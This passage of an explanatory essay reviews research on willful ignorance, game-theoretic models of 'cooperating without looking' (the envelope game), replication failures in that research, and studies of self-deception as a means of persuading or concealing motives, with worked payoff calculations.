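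The conditions favoured accurate reports. The researchers told participants at the start to pay attention to how they chose, and listed every feature in a table. Participants also had little reason to hide from themselves which features of a home they cared about. About half the participants in the studies of homes used only one feature, which is easy to report, but the average correlations were still 0.75 and 0.82 when these participants were excluded. People were less accurate about how they had combined the features. Between 35% and 47% described their method correctly, compared with about 17% expected by chance.

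The doctor could probably give a good account of how she weighs side effects against price. But her patients would most want to know about the conference's influence, and she would be less likely to report that accurately because she never meant to consider it, just as the people choosing stockings never meant to consider where the stockings were placed.

Morris argues that people could become aware of many such influences by attending to them. He compares them to the person in a gorilla suit who walks through a film of people passing a ball. Viewers who are counting passes often miss the gorilla, but they see it easily when they look for it. In one study he reviews, Hahn and colleagues explained to people what implicit attitudes are (automatic reactions, for example to social groups) and asked them to attend to their own. People could then predict their results on a test of these attitudes.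 In another, Claire Petitmengin and colleagues repeated the choice-blindness experiment and had an interviewer help some participants describe in detail how they had chosen. These participants noticed the switch 80% of the time. However, the interview may have helped them remember the face rather than their reasons. Morris regards the evidence for his hypothesis as suggestive at best.

Observing one's own mental processes is harder than spotting the gorilla in an attention experiment. Mental events can be over in hundredths of a second, and guided interviews often spend half an hour on a single moment. A doctor who needed this much help to see the influence would have access to it, but too slowly to use while a patient waited, just as people can't rewrite a habit in the middle of a conversation. Morris adds that people may glimpse an unflattering motive and quickly turn away from it, in which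 case their inattention is partly avoidance.

### Choosing not to find out

Dana, Weber and Kuang (2007), in *Exploiting Moral Wiggle Room*, designed the standard experiment on avoidance. Participants chose between $6 and $5 for themselves. In the open version, they knew that taking $6 would leave a stranger with $1, while taking $5 would give the stranger $5 too. About 74% took the $5.

In the hidden version, participants saw only their own payoffs. They knew that the stranger's payoffs were equally likely to be the same as in the open version or swapped between the two options. If they were swapped, the $6 option was better for both people. Participants could click a button to find out, at no cost. *Willful ignorance in social decisions* (Grossman and Hua, 2025) reports that 44% never clicked. When taking the $6 did hurt the stranger, only about 38% of participants chose the generous option.

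Someone who looks and always makes sure the stranger gets $5 earns $5.50 on average. Someone who takes the $6 without looking earns 50 cents more, but the stranger gets $3 on average. The person who didn't look can also tell herself that she would have been generous if she had known.

The original experiment was small, but *Ignorance by Choice* (Vu, Soraperra and colleagues, 2023) combined 56 treatment effects from similar experiments with 6,531 participants. It found that 40% of people avoided the information, and that people acted altruistically 15.6 percentage points less often when they could avoid it than when the experimenters provided it. According to Medical Xpress (2023), people who chose to look were 7 percentage points more generous than those who were given the information without asking, presumably because generous people are more willing to look. All the studies took place online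 or in laboratories in the United States and Western Europe.

Grossman and Hua report avoidance rates from 16% to 73% across 14 published articles. In experiments by Grossman, far fewer people remained ignorant when they had to choose whether to look than when not looking was the default, and fewer still when they would see the information unless they declined it. This is consistent with avoidance, since openly refusing to look is a poor excuse. But it would also happen if people were inattentive and just accepted the default.

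Vu and colleagues concluded that ignorance is mainly due to selfishness, partly because people who don't look are more likely to take the selfish option. But tho Pesch, Baumert and Fiedler (2026), in *Evidence for multiple motivational accounts of willful ignorance in prosocial decision making*, point out that people who weren't paying attention will also appear selfish. A person who hasn't looked expects the stranger to get $3 whichever option she takes, so she has no reason to give up a dollar.

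To separate the motives, the researchers had the same people make three kinds of decision. When participants divided money between themselves and a charity, 22.5% chose not to see what the charity would get. When they divided money between two charities and had to weigh fairness against the total amount, 20.4% didn't look, although they had nothing to gain personally. When one option was simply better for the charities, 13.5% still didn't look.

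Of the people who didn't look when their own money was at stake, a third didn't look in the other two situations either, which suggests inattention. Another 19% also avoided the trade-off between the charities, so they may just dislike hard choices. About 41% avoided looking only when their own money was at stake. Roughly half of these, or 21% of everyone who hadn't looked, were generous when they had to see the consequences and selfish when they could avoid them, as we would expect from people who want an excuse. The percentages may differ elsewhere, because less generous participants were more likely to drop out of the study. But they suggest that many of the 40% in the meta-analysis weren't deliberately avoiding anything.

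In these experiments, people avoid facts about others, not about themselves. The doctor's unopened chart would show her both kinds of fact, since it would reveal what she has been doing to her patients and why.

### What a partner can rely on

The doctor's patients would be better off if she knew about the influence, and the remedy depends on why she doesn't. If she has no access to it, asking her to reflect is useless, and the hospital should ban such trips or let someone else review her prescriptions. If her access is slow, she needs time away from her patients to reflect. If she is inattentive, a reminder on the prescription form may be enough. If she is avoiding the chart, the hospital has to show it to her or give her a reason to open it.

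In the caps game, by contrast, examining her loyalty too closely might lead Rose to drop it, so Bill may benefit if she doesn't. If she can't see what makes her loyal, she needs no reason to avoid looking, and Bill doesn't have to do anything.

If she could look, however, she might gain by it. Suppose there is a one in four chance that she would see her loyalty as mere habit and keep her cap after getting Bill's. She values the cap at 1, so looking would gain her 0.25 on average. If Bill would refuse a later exchange worth 2 to her after catching her looking, that would deter her as long as his chance of catching her was more than one in eight. He might catch her that often if she had to open a letter to find out, but he can hardly watch her think. He therefore has to hope that she would rather not know, or that she would lose more than she gained by letting him down.

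If Rose's access to her motives is merely slow, Bill is protected only until she has time to examine them. If she is merely inattentive, he is protected until something makes her think about her motives, and he could cause that himself by asking why she is so loyal. He therefore can't test whether she is merely inattentive without risking the inattention he relies on. Nisbett and Wilson argue that some influences work only because people are unaware of them, which is a reason to take this risk seriously. For example, people are less likely to help someone in distress when others are present, and they would surely try to correct for this if they knew.

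### Who is to blame for not knowing

If the doctor has no access to the influence, we can't reasonably blame her for failing to notice it. We may still blame her for accepting the trip if she knew that gifts sway doctors in general, since she could have inferred that they would sway her too. If she is inattentive, how much we blame her depends on how easily she could have noticed the influence. If she is avoiding the truth, she has chosen her ignorance, so it excuses her much less.

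Courts make a similar distinction. Under the doctrine of *wilful blindness*, they can treat people who deliberately avoid learning a fact as if they knew it. In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), the US Supreme Court set two basic requirements: the person must believe that the fact is very probably true, and must take deliberate steps to avoid learning it. A doctor who is almost sure that the trip has swayed her and asks the hospital not to send her the chart arguably meets both requirements, while a doctor who forgets to open it meets neither.

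Outside the courts, people seem to be more lenient. Grossman and Hua cite an experiment by Bartling, Engl and Weber in which even wilful ignorance partly protected people from blame. This leniency gives a doctor who suspects the truth another reason not to open her chart. That reason would disappear only if her patients blamed her about as much for refusing to look as for knowingly favouring the company.

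## Cooperating without checking the cost

Refusing to look can harm other people, as when the doctor spares herself by leaving her chart unopened, but it can also reassure them. When you ask a colleague to proofread a paper, you will probably think better of her if she agrees at once than if she first asks how long it is. You may get the same help either way, but her question suggests that she would refuse if the paper were long enough, and your next one may be longer.

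*Cooperate without looking* (Hoffman, Yoeli and Nowak, 2015) uses this example to introduce a model of why we trust people who help without working out the cost. It traces the idea to the biologist Robert Trivers, who warned in 1971 that someone who makes amends out of calculation may cheat later if the calculation changes. The helper we trust ignores the cost to herself, but someone who avoids finding out what her choices cost others, as many people did in the experiments on wilful ignorance, gives them little reason to trust her.

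### The envelope game

Suppose Bill relies on Rose for a favour every week. Each week, or round, goes as follows:

1. Rose receives a sealed envelope. The note inside states how much she could gain this week by letting Bill down. This temptation is low with probability *p* and high with probability 1 − *p*.
2. She opens the envelope or leaves it closed.
3. She helps Bill or defects. She can make this depend on the size of the temptation only if she has looked.
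4. Bill, who has seen whether she looked and what she did, continues the relationship or ends it. If he continues, there is another round with probability *w*.

When Rose helps, she gets *a* and Bill gets *b*, both positive. When she defects, she gets *L* if the temptation is low and *H* if it is high, while Bill gets *d*, which is negative. Even *L* is greater than *a*, so she would always defect if there were only one round.

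Let *a* be 1 and *w* be 0.8. The relationship then lasts 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5 rounds on average if nobody ends it, so it is worth 5 to Rose if she always helps. Let the temptation be 2 with probability 0.6 and 8 with probability 0.4, so its average is 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4.

If Bill leaves only when Rose defects, she loses nothing by looking. In a week when she finds an 8, she takes it, because it is worth more than the whole relationship. If Bill instead leaves as soon as she looks, helping afterwards won't keep him, so she might as well defect whatever she finds. That gives her 4.4 on average, compared with 5 if she leaves the envelope closed and helps. The table shows Rose's expected total for each strategy.

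| Rose's strategy | Bill leaves if she looks | Bill leaves if she defects | Bill always leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never looks, always helps | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| Looks, always helps | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| Looks, helps only if the temptation is low | 3.8 | 7.3 | 3.8 |
| Always defects | 4.4 | 4.4 | 4.4 |

In general, helping without looking is an equilibrium, with Bill leaving if she looks, when

*a*/(1 − *w*) ≥ *pL* + (1 − *p*)*H*.

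The left side is the value of the relationship and the right side is the average temptation. If Bill leaves only when she defects, Rose can look and still help every time only when

*a*/(1 − *w*) ≥ *H*,

because the relationship then has to be worth more than the largest temptation she could find. With these temptations, not looking sustains cooperation once relationships last 4.4 rounds on average, while cooperation with open envelopes needs 8.

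If the relationship lasts longer than that, Bill needn't care whether Rose looks. Hoffman and colleagues give the example of a business partner who could cut you out of a deal but would lose far more by ending the partnership. But if the high temptation rose from 8 to 10, the average would be 5.2, and Rose would do better to defect at once, without opening anything. Her habit of not looking therefore protects Bill against a single large temptation, but not against a lasting increase in what she could get elsewhere.

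Rose can understand her own motives completely, like the patient actor who learned a language to win other people's trust. But she doesn't know a particular fact about this week, and Bill can see that she doesn't.

### Why Bill would leave someone who looks

Bill's threat to leave has to be credible too. Suppose he gets 1 when Rose helps and −3 when she defects. If she looks and helps only when the temptation is low, he gets 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 per round on average, so he is better off without her. The general condition is

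*pb* + (1 − *p*)*d* < 0.

If Rose's defection left him with −1 instead of −3, he would average 0.2 per round. He would then accept a partner who sometimes defected, so Rose would have no reason to keep the envelope closed.

With the original payoffs, Bill stays with a partner who looks unless the high temptation comes up more than a quarter of the time. Rose keeps the envelope closed only if the high temptation comes up no more than half the time. So not looking helps when the high temptation is common enough to worry Bill but not so common that Rose would give in to it without looking.

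Bill would gain nothing by watching whether Rose looks if she were certain never to do so. Hoffman and colleagues argue that he does better by watching if there is even a small chance that she will look, and they prove that the equilibrium still holds when there is such a chance.

Rose's help is more informative when she leaves the envelope closed. The closed envelope alone doesn't prove that she will help, since a cheat can leave it closed and defect anyway, so not looking doesn't produce a separating equilibrium by itself. Suppose half of all partners always help, and the other half look and help only when the temptation is low. After three favours in a row with open envelopes, there is still an 18% chance that a partner is of the second kind. A single favour with a closed envelope rules that out for that week, because the partner couldn't have known that the temptation was low.

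### How the habit could spread

Few people make these calculations. Hoffman and colleagues think we are guided by feelings and principles, such as a sense that it is wrong even to ask. They tested whether learning or evolution could produce these by simulating two populations, one of people in Rose's position and one of people in Bill's. In each population, strategies that earned more became more common. They ran the simulation 10,000 times for 50 values of *a*, starting each run from a random mixture of the strategies in the table, and recorded what was left after 1,000 generations.

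The populations settled into one of three states:

- Everyone in Rose's position defects, and most people in Bill's position always leave. This is an equilibrium whatever the payoffs.
- Everyone in Rose's position helps without looking. Some of their partners would leave if they looked, and the rest would leave only if they defected.
- Everyone in Rose's position helps, though some of them look, and their partners leave only if they defect.

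Each state was stable under the same conditions as the corresponding equilibrium.

When nobody looks at the temptation before helping, tolerant partners, who accept looking, do just as well as strict partners, who don't, so both kinds can coexist. But if too few partners are strict, looking starts to pay off. In the example with temptations of 2 and 8, a person who looks and helps only when the temptation is low gets 3.8 from a strict partner and 7.3 from a tolerant one, compared with 5 from either if she never looks. She therefore gains by looking unless at least 66% of partners are strict. A community could lose the habit of not looking because too many people had become tolerant, even if nobody had yet taken advantage of their tolerance.

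### When the two will meet only once

In the repeated game, Bill can punish Rose by ending the relationship. *Cooperate without Looking in a Non-Repeated Game* (Hilbe, Hoffman and Nowak, 2015) shows that not looking at the cost can also help people who deal with each other only once.

Suppose Bill wants to pay Rose to look after his dog for a weekend. If he doesn't hire her, both get a payoff of 0. If he hires her and she looks after the dog, both get 1. If she leaves the dog alone for any reason, Bill gets −9. On four weekends out of five, she has nothing better to do and would get 0 by leaving the dog. On the fifth, friends invite her to a party, and she would get 3 by leaving the dog to go. Before Bill decides whether to hire her, she can check her messages in front of him.

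Hilbe and colleagues solve the game backwards from the last decision. If Rose hasn't checked, she expects 0.2 × 3 = 0.6 from leaving the dog and 1 from staying, so she stays. If she has checked, she stays unless there is a party. Bill would then expect 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 9 = −1 from hiring her, so he doesn't. Rose foresees this and doesn't check her phone.

If *p* is the probability that there is no party, and *L* and *H* are what she gets by leaving the dog without and with one, she helps without looking when

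(*H* − *a*)/(*H* − *L*) ≤ *p* < −*d*/(*b* − *d*).

Here *p* must be at least 2/3 and less than 0.9. If parties are more common than this range allows, she would leave the dog without checking, so Bill hires nobody. If they are rarer, Bill hires her even though she checks, and accepts the small risk. The same result holds when there are more than two possible temptations.

Bill's payoff from a defection can also vary with Rose's. Not looking is most likely to be an equilibrium when the occasions that most tempt Rose to defect are also those when defecting would hurt Bill most. Rose does better on average by taking jobs caring for other people's dogs and occasionally missing a party than by not getting those jobs. An outsider who learned only that she had missed a good party for someone else's dog might think her selfless.

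The one-off game is more restrictive than it may look, because on most weekends Rose gains by doing what Bill wants. In the caps game, by contrast, she gains 1 by keeping her cap whatever else is true. If that gain varied but never fell below zero, she would still defect without looking, and Bill would learn nothing useful from seeing her leave the envelope closed. So not looking doesn't lead to cooperation in a one-off Prisoner's Dilemma.

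The game also gives Rose only one chance to look, before Bill decides. If she could check her messages on Saturday night, after he had gone, she would, and she would go to any party she found. Bill would foresee this and not hire her, even if she had not looked on Friday, so her ignorance has to last until she has acted. This problem is close to MacIntosh's objection to constrained maximisation, that Rose has no reason to keep her disposition once she has Bill's cap.

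Hilbe and colleagues also simulated populations in which people copy those who do better. At the start, nobody looked at the cost, everyone defected, and all partners refused to deal with them. Cooperation without looking could still emerge, and backward reasoning predicted the outcome reasonably well as long as people had a strong enough tendency to copy the more successful.

### Friends, politicians and strangers

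Hoffman and colleagues use their envelope model to explain several behaviours that otherwise seem odd. For example, people take offence when a close friend repays a kindness immediately, but not when a stranger does. In the model, friends help because of the friendship's long-run value, so a friend who repays at once seems to have been keeping track of favours. If friends helped each other only to get help in return, they should welcome prompt repayment.

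The model may also explain why voters dislike politicians who change their views with the polls. A politician who supported gay marriage only once it became popular may abandon it if it becomes unpopular. Hoffman and colleagues add that campaigners for women's rights have reason to distrust him too, even if he has always been on their side, because he might drop their cause if it became unpopular. Voters still want him to weigh some costs, such as the likely deaths in a war, but not the votes he might lose by opposing it.

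In a variation of the game, if Rose looks, she learns how likely she and Bill are to meet again. People who never ask whether they will meet someone again can be trusted even in a one-time encounter, which might be why participants in anonymous experiments give money to strangers. This version predicts that someone who helped when she thought nobody could repay her will earn more goodwill than someone who knew she could be repaid. Hoffman and colleagues cite a laboratory experiment with that result.

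Most of these observations predate the model, and other theories can explain some of them. For example, a friend who repays a favour at once may offend because she seems to want to be free of the friendship. Experiments that vary whether people can check the cost, and who can see them check, would provide better evidence.

### Experiments on being watched

Jordan, Hoffman and colleagues (2016) ran two experiments in *Uncalculating cooperation is used to signal trustworthiness*. In one, participants who could pay to help someone chose whether to find out the exact cost. In the other, the researchers measured how long participants spent considering the cost. In both, some participants knew that others could see how they decided, while some knew that this would stay private.

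People were more likely to help without calculating the cost when others could observe how they decided. Others trusted those who helped this way more than those who had weighed the cost, and they were in fact more trustworthy. The model predicts these results. The effect of being observed also counts against the idea that people skip the calculation only to save mental effort, since calculating takes the same effort whether or not anyone is watching.

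But an attempt to repeat one of the main results failed. In *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market*, Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues (2024) repeated 26 online experiments from the journal that had published Jordan and colleagues' work. They chose 24 because forecasters had rated them especially likely or unlikely to replicate. They picked the other two at random, including Jordan and colleagues' experiment, so they didn't single it out as doubtful.

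Holzmeister and colleagues tried to replicate one central result from each article. Jordan and colleagues' result came from 735 participants, while the replication had 1,826 and found no significant effect in the original direction. The new effect was also significantly different from the original (p = .039). Across the 12 experiments that failed to replicate, the new effects averaged 3% to 5% of the size of the original ones, depending on the method of averaging.

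The replication could have missed a small effect. Holzmeister and colleagues chose a sample size that gave them a 90% chance of detecting an effect two thirds as large as the original, but only about a 37% chance of detecting one a third as large. They also did not test everything Jordan and colleagues reported, which included claims about what people do when watched, whom observers trust and who deserves that trust. FORRT's atlas of replications lists no other attempt, so the remaining claims rest on the original data alone. There is now less reason to trust those data, because the one result that another team checked did not replicate.

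The mathematics still shows what people would gain by not looking if their partners noticed and cared. But after the failure, the most direct evidence that real partners do notice and care is weak.

Related evidence about quick decisions has also weakened. Hoffman and colleagues tried to explain why people who decide quickly cooperate more, an effect that Rand, Greene and Nowak reported in 2012. They suggested that people decide intuitively partly to show that they aren't weighing the cost. They also cited a study in which readers thought better of someone who returned a lost wallet without hesitating than of someone who hesitated. But the registered replication by Bouwmeester et al. (2017), which followed a plan fixed in advance, found no causal effect of time pressure on cooperation. Quick deciders may still be more cooperative on average, since someone who is keen to help has little to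 think about.

Deliberate signals can also be informative. The research laboratory LEVYNA describes three experiments, with more than 2,200 participants, on how people signal their commitment to a group. Under time pressure, expensive signals separated cooperative people from selfish ones more clearly, but they didn't consistently predict who would cooperate later. When participants had more time, cooperative people tended to choose cheap signals, and these predicted their later cooperation more reliably. A partner who stops to think may therefore still intend to cooperate.

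### People who look seem more selfish than they are

In *To know or not to know?*, Capraro and Kuilder (2015) tested whether observers distrust people who check the cost of cooperating, and whether that distrust is justified. They recruited 1,088 people in the United States through an online labour market. Some chose between a fair option, which gave them and a stranger 20 cents each, and a selfish one, which gave them 30 cents and the stranger 10.

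One group saw these amounts from the start. A second group knew only which option was fair and which would benefit them at the stranger's expense, and could not learn the amounts. A third group could choose whether to see the amounts. Other participants guessed what the people in each group had done and earned 20 cents for a correct guess.

The observers guessed that 73.8% of the people who had chosen to look at the amounts would take the selfish option, but only 50.9% did. Their guess was about 12 percentage points lower for people who had seen the amounts without asking, even though the people who asked were no more selfish than those who hadn't needed to. The observers' guesses were accurate on average in all the other cases, so they weren't simply cynical.

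Only about 10% of the people who could choose left the amounts hidden. They were not significantly more generous than the comparison group, and observers did not expect them to be, though there were too few of them to draw a firm conclusion. Since about 90% looked at the amounts, those who looked could hardly have been much more selfish than average, yet observers seem to have treated looking as revealing.

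Capraro and Kuilder's experiment supports only part of the model. Observers do think less of people who look, so people have a reason not to look when others are watching. But looking did not predict selfishness, so observers would have done better to ignore it. Looking may predict selfishness among participants with no experience of such games. In that group, 54% of those who looked were selfish, compared with 43% of those who had seen the amounts from the start, but the group was small and the difference could easily be due to chance.

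The experiment also differs from the envelope game in ways that may have made looking harmless. In the game, looking is dangerous because it lets Rose pick out the weeks when she would gain most by defecting. In the experiment, the amounts never varied, so everyone who looked found the same 10-cent temptation. Looking also revealed what the stranger would get. Some people may have looked to find out how much the selfish option would hurt someone else, which is the kind of harm we want people to consider.

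### Looks that nobody sees

The envelope model assumes that Rose can't look while appearing not to. Suppose instead that Bill notices only some of her looks, and leaves if he catches her looking or if she defects. If he notices each look with probability *v*, and she looks every week and helps only when the temptation is 2, she can expect

3.8/[1 − 0.48(1 − *v*)]

in total. This is exactly 5 when *v* is one half. So if Bill would catch her less than half the time, she does better by looking. At 30%, for example, she would get 5.7.

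Hoffman and colleagues argue that others can often tell when someone is checking the cost of cooperating. People who deliberate take longer to answer, their pupils widen and their hearts beat faster, and some blush or stammer. People also have to ask questions to get information. Hoffman and colleagues use this point to distinguish their account of love from Frank's, in which people who are visibly in love have committed themselves to staying. Critics objected that someone could be in love today and leave tomorrow. Hoffman and colleagues need only assume that people can't weigh up the alternatives while appearing not to, which they consider more realistic. But they accept that nobody has shown that people couldn't learn to display love while still considering the alternatives.

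The assumption that Bill can see whether Rose checks the cost seems safest when checking takes an outward act, such as opening a letter, suggesting a prenuptial agreement or flirting with a stranger. A language model that reasons in writing before it chooses also leaves a record that others can inspect. The assumption is much less safe when Rose already has the information. If she remembers that her friends are having a party on Saturday, she doesn't need to look at anything, and Bill can't see her remember.

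Rose's ignorance may hurt both of them even when Bill can see every look. In a week when the temptation is 8, Rose gives up 7 by helping, since she gets 1 instead of 8. Bill gains only 4, since he gets 1 instead of −3. Together they would be 3 better off if she didn't help, but she hasn't looked, so neither of them finds out. The temptation is 8 in 40% of weeks, so together they lose an average of 1.2 a week compared with the best they could do.

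Hoffman and colleagues see the same problem in taboos, which often forbid people even to consider a trade-off. People who observe a taboo gain others' trust, but society loses the benefit of options that nobody may discuss. They give the ban on euthanasia as an example of a policy that may be worse for society for this reason. This account of taboos is a prediction of their model, and they note that nobody has yet shown that taboos tend to arise where temptations are rare, large and harmful to others.

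Sometimes compensation can recover the loss. Suppose Bill stays as long as each week Rose either helps him or pays him 5. She can now open every envelope. When she finds a 2, she helps, because paying would leave her with −3. When she finds an 8, she takes it and pays, which leaves her with 3 and Bill with 2. On average she gets 1.8 a week and he gets 1.4, instead of 1 each. She won't keep the whole 8, because she would save 5 but lose the future of the relationship, which is worth 7.2 to her. Bill doesn't need to know what was in the envelope or whether she opened it. But the arrangement works only for harms that money can compensate, and a friend who offered to pay for letting you down might well offend you more than one who asked how many pages there were.

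## Self-deception as a way of concealing motives

A motive can affect what Rose does even if she doesn't know she has it, unlike the contents of an envelope she leaves closed. In his 1976 foreword to Richard Dawkins's *The Selfish Gene*, the biologist Robert Trivers suggested that people deceive themselves in order to deceive others better. If he was right, a partner who doesn't know her own motives may be more dangerous than one who does.

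*Self-deception* means holding a false belief about oneself or the world because one is motivated to hold it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Deception* (2006) describes two puzzles that arise from treating it as lying to oneself. A liar knows the truth and her victim doesn't, so it seems that someone who lies to herself must both believe and disbelieve the same thing. She must also carry out a deceitful plan without noticing it. Some philosophers therefore divide the mind into a part that deceives and a part that is deceived. Others, such as Alfred Mele, think that most cases involve no plan. For example, a mother who dreads hearing that her daughter has learning difficulties may read the evidence in a biased way. Trivers's hypothesis is compatible with both views, since someone who believes her own story will look sincere however she came to believe it.

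### How self-deception could help a cheat

Von Hippel and Trivers (2011), in *The evolution and psychology of self-deception*, argue that people who knowingly deceive others tend to give themselves away. A man selling a car he knows has a bad gearbox has to keep both the truth and his story in mind, and a buyer may notice the strain. If he has persuaded himself that the gearbox's noise is harmless, he has nothing to suppress. He may also be punished less if the buyer finds out, because people punish lies more harshly than honest mistakes. If he also overrates himself, his confidence may win him customers and friends.

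Von Hippel and Trivers explain how a person can be both deceiver and deceived by pointing to mental processes that can operate separately, such as conscious and unconscious memories. For example, a driver might avoid taking his car up hills without ever consciously thinking that the gearbox is failing.

One objection to the hypothesis that self-deception helps people conceal their motives is that lying is already easy. In laboratory studies, people detect lies only slightly better than chance, so self-deception would seem to add little protection. People may detect lies better outside the laboratory, where they have more time and more at stake. Many lies may also go undetected because the liars believe them, but that reply makes the hypothesis hard to test.

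In their commentary *Protesting too much*, McKay, Mijović-Prelec and Prelec object that von Hippel and Trivers treat deception purely as a performance. If a smooth performance were all that mattered, they ask, why isn't everyone a psychopath? A psychopath can lie knowingly without guilt and so has less need to deceive himself. They suggest that self-deception instead spares people the discomfort of knowing they are treacherous. On this account, a car dealer deceives himself to keep his self-respect, and deceives his customers better as a side effect.

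They also ask why the dealer should believe what he tells himself rather than discount it as he would another dealer's sales talk. In Scientific American's *Living a Lie*, the cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier suggests that overconfidence may backfire in the long run. For example, a dealer who believes his gearboxes are good will also buy bad ones.

### Do people paid to persuade convince themselves?

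Smith, Trivers and von Hippel (2017), in *Self-deception facilitates interpersonal persuasion*, ran one of the first direct tests. They asked 306 people online to write a speech about a fictional man called Mark and offered a bonus for persuasiveness. Some had to make him seem likable, others had to make him seem unlikable, and the rest could give their honest impression. Before writing, participants watched short videos of Mark and could stop at any point. For some, the videos began with good deeds, such as returning a wallet, and ended with bad ones, such as punching a friend. Others saw the bad deeds first.

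People paid to praise Mark stopped watching sooner when his good deeds were shown first. They came to like him more, and other participants found their speeches more convincing. People paid to criticise him showed the reverse pattern. This fits Trivers's hypothesis. But people who stop early have also seen fewer awkward facts that they would need to leave out, which might improve their speeches whether or not they believe them.

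Peter Schwardmann and Joël van der Weele separated the two steps in *Deception and Self-Deception* (2019). They gave 288 people in Munich an intelligence test and told half of them that they could later earn €15 by convincing "employers" that they had done well. Everyone then privately estimated their chance of being in the top two of their group of four. The payment scheme rewarded honest estimates, so exaggerating would have lost them money.

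Accurate estimates would have averaged 50%. People who didn't know about the interviews gave 57.8% on average, and those who did gave 62.0%. This difference was only just significant (p = .049), and was no longer significant without one unusually pessimistic person. But in a second experiment with 400 people, the difference was larger, 54.4% against 60.8% (p = .006). The prospect of persuading someone therefore seems to raise people's confidence, though in the first experiment they were already overconfident without it.

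To test whether confidence persuades, the researchers gave the candidates unreliable feedback. The computer showed each candidate a black or a red ball. Candidates in the top two had a 75% chance of seeing a black ball, and the others had a 25% chance, so some people became more confident through luck alone. Each candidate then sat opposite an employer and stated in a single sentence how likely they were to be in the top two. For each percentage point that the feedback added to a candidate's private confidence, the employer's estimate rose by about 0.32 points. Most of this effect remained after the researchers adjusted for the number the candidate had stated, so employers were apparently also responding to how candidates looked or sounded.

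Together, the two results imply a small benefit. If the prospect of an interview adds 4 to 6 points of confidence, and each of those points raises an employer's estimate by 0.32 points, self-deception raises the estimate by one or two points. That might decide a close contest, but it would rarely make a weak candidate look strong. Some employers also received a three-minute lesson in spotting lies. According to Trivers's hypothesis, sincere confidence should matter more when observers are better at spotting lies. These employers didn't seem to respond to sincere confidence at all, but a fault in the random feedback made the result hard to interpret.

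Soldà, Ke and colleagues (2020) found the same pattern in *Strategically delusional*. They paid some participants to judge their own test performance accurately and others to convince a group that they had done well. Those who expected to persuade others were more likely to overestimate themselves. When they could look for information about their performance, they searched in ways that brought more flattering feedback, and their added confidence made them more persuasive. Von Hippel worked on both this study and the study of Mark. However, Burro and Castagnetti (2024), in *The ego is no fool*, report no motivated belief formation in strategic interactions.

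Scientific American reports that von Hippel and other colleagues followed almost 1,000 Australian high school boys for two years. Boys who overrated their athletic ability became more popular over time, but those who overrated their intelligence didn't. Neither kind of overconfidence predicted better mental health or performance.

These studies all concern beliefs about ability or about another person. None tested whether people hide from themselves a plan to exploit someone, which is what matters most to Bill. An experimenter could test this in a trust game by telling only some trustees that they will first meet their partner face to face, then asking all the trustees to predict privately whether they will return the money. If Trivers's hypothesis is right, those who expect to meet their partner will be more likely to predict that they will return it and will win more trust, but they will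 return no more money than the others.

### Sending signals to oneself

*Self-deception as self-signalling* (Mijović-Prelec and Prelec, 2010) explains self-deception without assuming it is aimed at anyone else. It describes a doctoral student who had little to show for six years' work but announced at a party that she would finish within the year. When a friend laughed and said she would never finish, she threw her sherry in his face. Simple overoptimism would not easily explain why the remark hurt so much.

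Their model distinguishes three beliefs. A *deep belief* drives what a person does but is largely hidden from her. A *stated belief* is what she says, and an *experienced belief* is what she feels to be true after hearing herself say it. Because she can't inspect her deep belief, she treats her own words and actions as evidence of it, much as an observer would. This gives her a reason to produce flattering evidence. If *θ* is her hidden characteristic, the total value to her of an action *x* is

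*V*(*x*) = *u*(*x*, *θ*) + *λ* E[*v*(*θ*) | *x*].

The first term is what she gets from the action itself. The second is how good she expects her hidden characteristic to be, given that she has done *x*, and *λ* is the weight she puts on this news. If she could see *θ* directly, she would learn nothing new about it from her actions, so the second term would not affect her choice.

An experiment by George Quattrone and Amos Tversky shows people creating such evidence. Participants held a hand in cold water for as long as they could bear it. The researchers then told some of them that a healthy heart increases tolerance of cold after exercise, and others that it reduces tolerance. After a minute on an exercise bicycle, most people's tolerance shifted in the direction they had been told indicated a healthy heart, although changing how long they held a hand in the water couldn't improve their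 hearts. A significant minority later admitted trying to influence the result, and these participants were pessimistic about their hearts.

Mijović-Prelec and Prelec designed an experiment in which self-deception would cost people money. First, 85 Princeton students judged whether each of 100 Korean characters looked more male or more female, earning two cents whenever they agreed with an earlier group's majority. They then saw the characters again in random order, but this time they guessed "male" or "female" before each one appeared and classified it once they saw it, earning two cents for each correct answer. A student who guessed "male" and then saw a female-looking character could admit the mistake or decide that the character looked male after all.

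Suppose a student has guessed "male", and her deep belief that the character is male is equally likely to be anything from 0% to 100%. Suppose also that feeling certain she guessed right would be worth *s* cents to her, and feeling half certain would be worth half as much. In a simplified version of the model, answering "male" leaves her 50 percentage points more confident in her guess than answering "female" would, which is worth *s*/2 cents. She therefore answers "male" even when she deeply believes "female" is more likely, as long as this lowers her expected earnings by less than *s*/2 cents. Her confidence afterwards depends on whether she takes her answer at face value or allows for the influence of her wish to be right.

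| Value of feeling certain (*s*) | How often she confirms her guess | Confidence after confirming, at face value | Confidence after confirming, allowing for the wish | Confidence after admitting a mistake, allowing for the wish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 cents | 60% | 75% | 70% | 20% |
| 2.4 cents | 80% | 75% | 60% | 10% |
| 4 cents | 100% | 75% | 50% | 0% |

In the last row, a student who knows her own bias learns nothing by confirming her guess, but still confirms it every time because admitting a mistake would remove all hope. Mijović-Prelec and Prelec compare this to a ritual. The doctoral student may not have believed that she would finish within the year, but if she had said that she wouldn't, she would certainly have believed it.

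To vary how much students wanted their guesses to be right, the researchers offered $40 bonuses to the three best guessers in one group and the three best classifiers in another. When the bonus was for classifying, students changed their original classification to match their guess in 18.3% of trials and changed it to contradict their guess in 11.7%. When the bonus was for guessing, the figures were 23.4% and 8.6%. Any effect a guess had on how a character looks wouldn't explain this difference between the groups.

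Students gained the most confidence from confirming a guess when they confirmed about 65% of their guesses. The most biased students confirmed 76% on average, and did so quickly, but gained no confidence. Mijović-Prelec and Prelec think these students partly knew that they couldn't be guessing so well. This interpretation fits the model, but the researchers inferred the students' awareness from how often they confirmed their guesses and did not measure it directly.

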